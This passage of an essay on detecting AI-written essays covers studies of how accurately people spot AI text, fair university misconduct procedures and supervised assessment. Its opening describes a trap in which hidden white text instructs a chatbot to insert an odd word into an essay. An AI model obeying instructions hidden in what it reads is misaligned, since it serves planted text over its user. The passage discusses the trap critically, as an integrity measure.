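A chatbot's answer to whether it wrote the essay is worthless as evidence. Some American colleges suggest a trap like ICML's, in which an instruction in white text makes a model insert an odd word or metaphor. The resulting evidence doesn't depend on writing style and can be strong, but Bassett and colleagues object that the trap relies on deceiving students. It can also falsely implicate a blind student whose screen reader reads the hidden instruction aloud.

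### How well people recognise AI text

The reviewer might also trust her own reading. Some people are very good at recognizing AI writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five freelancers judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles, each under 1,000 words, were written by a human or by AI. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times*, and a model wrote a counterpart to each with the same title and subtitle. In one of the five batches of 60, the AI articles had been paraphrased, and in another the model had been told to avoid typical signs of AI writing.

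All five readers often used language models in their writing work, and they received no training or feedback on their answers. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles, which was AI-written. It correctly classified all 150 human-written articles, but with a sample that size, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

Individually, the experts were less reliable. Their false positive rates over all five batches were 1.3%, 2%, 6%, 6.7% and 12%, and one expert wrongly suspected 30% of the human articles in a single batch. Another missed every AI article in the batch designed to look human. Four people who rarely or never used models for writing did little better than chance on the first batch. They flagged about half of the human articles and were nearly as confident as the experts.

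A lecturer marking alone is a single reader, and she may not know how well she can detect AI-written text. The experts also relied heavily on clues similar to those a detector uses. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, so their agreement with a detector is only partly independent of it. But they also gave reasons, which a student can answer. At $2 an article, five such opinions would cost $10, which a university could pay for flagged essays, provided it first tested the readers on student work.

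Newer tests mostly involve people who weren't selected that way, and the results are much worse. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Average accuracy was 58% in the studies of application statements, essays and manuscripts. Trainee teachers judging school essays scored 49.9%, the same as guessing. Two people who rated applicants to a physical therapy programme were exceptions, scoring 97% and 99%, but two is a tiny sample.

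One of the studies tested 63 university lecturers on academic texts in German. They recognised 57% of the AI texts but wrongly suspected 36% of the human ones. If the odds that a text was AI-written were already 9 to 1, such a lecturer's suspicion would raise them to about 15 to 1 at most, and by less if the lecturer had noticed the same features as the detector.

Two other experiments from 2026 give little reason to trust a reader's impression of whether AI wrote a text. The 1,054 participants in *Can Humans Tell?* could not reliably distinguish human from AI news texts. But about 98% of the texts were AI-written, so the experiment is poor evidence about false accusations. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, 251 judges chose the more human of two texts by writers who all had access to a chatbot. Their choices didn't depend on how much the writers had relied on AI, though they slightly favored writers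 who had been warned that software would check the result.

### A fair procedure

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews students' complaints against universities in England and Wales. Its guidance, together with a new procedure at Oxford, supplies most of the parts of a fair process:

1. **Notice.** The university tells the student in writing which rule she may have broken and why it thinks so. Oxford does this as soon as possible after someone reports a case, according to the University of Oxford's *Student Disciplinary Procedure (Academic Cases)* (2026).
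2. **Sight of the evidence.** The OIA's *Casework note* says that the student should get all of it, including the detector's report. If the university compares the essay with her earlier work, she should know which pieces it used. If it relies on a file's metadata, it should explain what it thinks the data show.
3. **Time to answer.** She can submit notes and drafts, describe how she worked and bring someone to a meeting. Oxford gives at least two working days' notice of an interview, which is short for someone who has to find old drafts.
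4. **A decision-maker other than the accuser.** The OIA's *Disciplinary procedures* call for an investigator with no earlier involvement and a panel that comes to the case afresh. At Oxford a caseworker investigates, and a senior officer called a Proctor, or a panel, decides.
5. **A stated standard of proof.** Universities usually apply the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. The university has to prove its case, and the student doesn't have to disprove it.
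6. **Written reasons.** These cover both the finding and the penalty, including why a lighter penalty would not do.
7. **An appeal to someone new.** Oxford has a separate appeal panel, though students may use it only on specified grounds. It aims to finish the whole process within 90 days, 20 of them for the appeal.

These steps are not excessive for an essay, because skipping them can lead to unfair treatment. One case summary in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student who had to attend an oral examination after Turnitin flagged some coursework. The examination took place long after the student had submitted the work, and the university shared none of its evidence beforehand. The examiners tested knowledge of the subject but never asked how the student had written the piece. The university then relied on that examination alone, and the OIA upheld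 the student's complaint.

In another case, a panel compared an autistic student's essay with the student's other work, but didn't share everything it relied on. The student said the detector had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as honest. The OIA found that the panel had not properly considered the student's planning notes or given sufficient reasons. The university then reconsidered the case and decided there had been no misconduct.

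A third university reported that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA found that the transcript recorded only that the student had used Google to look for synonyms, but it accepted the university's separate finding that someone else had given the student too much help. A fourth university relied heavily on invented references without explaining why it was not persuaded by the real sources and earlier drafts the student supplied. After the OIA raised concerns, the university offered to start again.

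All four universities had mishandled evidence of how the student worked, which is the evidence least likely to share the detector's errors. The OIA chose these cases as lessons, so they don't show how often this happens. In another case it published, a student who had failed to declare using AI told examiners that it had helped write a dissertation, and the OIA found the complaint not justified. Complaints involving AI have not grown rapidly, according to the OIA's *System under strain highlighted*. However, students who receive a light penalty may not bother to complain.

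The OIA's *Straightforward language* explains that the balance of probabilities, the standard of proof here, requires more than believing that something is likely to have happened. The decision has to rest on evidence. If the odds are 9 to 1 that flagged work used AI, a flag alone seems to make AI use more likely than not, but a panel that relied on it would wrongly punish about one flagged student in ten. The flag is weak evidence if the panel doesn't know how often the detector is wrong about writing like the student's.

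Oxford tells students that they don't have to answer questions, but that a refusal may count against them later. Bassett and colleagues think a refusal should not count against a student. Their position is safer where the detector supplied most of the evidence, because an anxious student may stay silent for reasons unrelated to AI.

Full hearings for every flag would overwhelm a large university. The OIA recommends giving students an early chance to respond, so that staff can drop a mistaken allegation or settle a minor one, with a record of what happened. Oxford also lets a student accept the breach and a proposed penalty without a full investigation. This saves time, but an honest student might accept a small penalty to avoid a 90-day wait, so staff should look at the student's drafts before they offer a penalty.

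A detector's result is also a poor basis for deciding how severe a penalty should be. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a test of 81 essays which suggested that Turnitin may overstate minor AI use and understate heavy use.

### Changing the task

A university can avoid much of this by setting work that doesn't need a detector. The University of Sydney divides assessment into two "lanes". Lane 1 consists of supervised, in-person assessments that verify what each student can do, according to its *Assessment feedback framework*. Staff can ban AI in these assessments or control how students use it. Lane 2 is unsupervised, and students may use AI and other resources to learn. Curtin University has a similar system and now tells its staff that banning AI in unsupervised work is "inadvisable" because the university can't reliably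 detect it.

A rule that staff can't enforce mainly restrains honest students, while those who break it get better marks. Davis warned instructors at Washington State that AI can earn passing grades on many types of university assessment, so even with a perfect procedure for flagged essays, instructors still wouldn't know whether students had written the unflagged ones themselves.

However, supervised (Lane 1) assessment costs more and takes more work, which is the reason the University of Sydney gave in a staff presentation for not supervising everything. It recommends placing such assessments at meaningful points in a degree. A 20-minute oral examination for each of 300 students takes 100 hours of one examiner's time. In a class of that size, the detector would flag about 28 essays, and investigating them at three hours each would take about 85 hours. Supervision may therefore take little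 more time than investigating flags properly, though much more than acting on the score alone, and it provides information about all 300 students.

The more serious objection is that some students do badly under supervision. *The off-ramp*, an essay critical of the two-lane approach, argues that the approach will roll back inclusive education because only supervised work will count as proof that a student deserves a degree. The autistic student in the OIA's case could not attend a disciplinary panel because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement, and could have found a compulsory oral examination just as difficult. Universities can offer extra time, a separate room or a different format, but each adjustment adds to the cost.

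A three-hour exam also can't test some skills, such as researching a 10,000-word dissertation. A supervisor could instead discuss the dissertation with the student every few weeks, which helps her learn and leaves evidence of her work without software that records her typing. Mount Royal's working group recommends a similar mixture of in-class writing, staged drafts and oral defences.

Journals and newspapers can't make their authors write under supervision, but they can ask for material that matters whether or not AI was involved, such as the data and code behind a result or a reporter's interview notes. An editor who can check this material has less need to know whether AI wrote the text.
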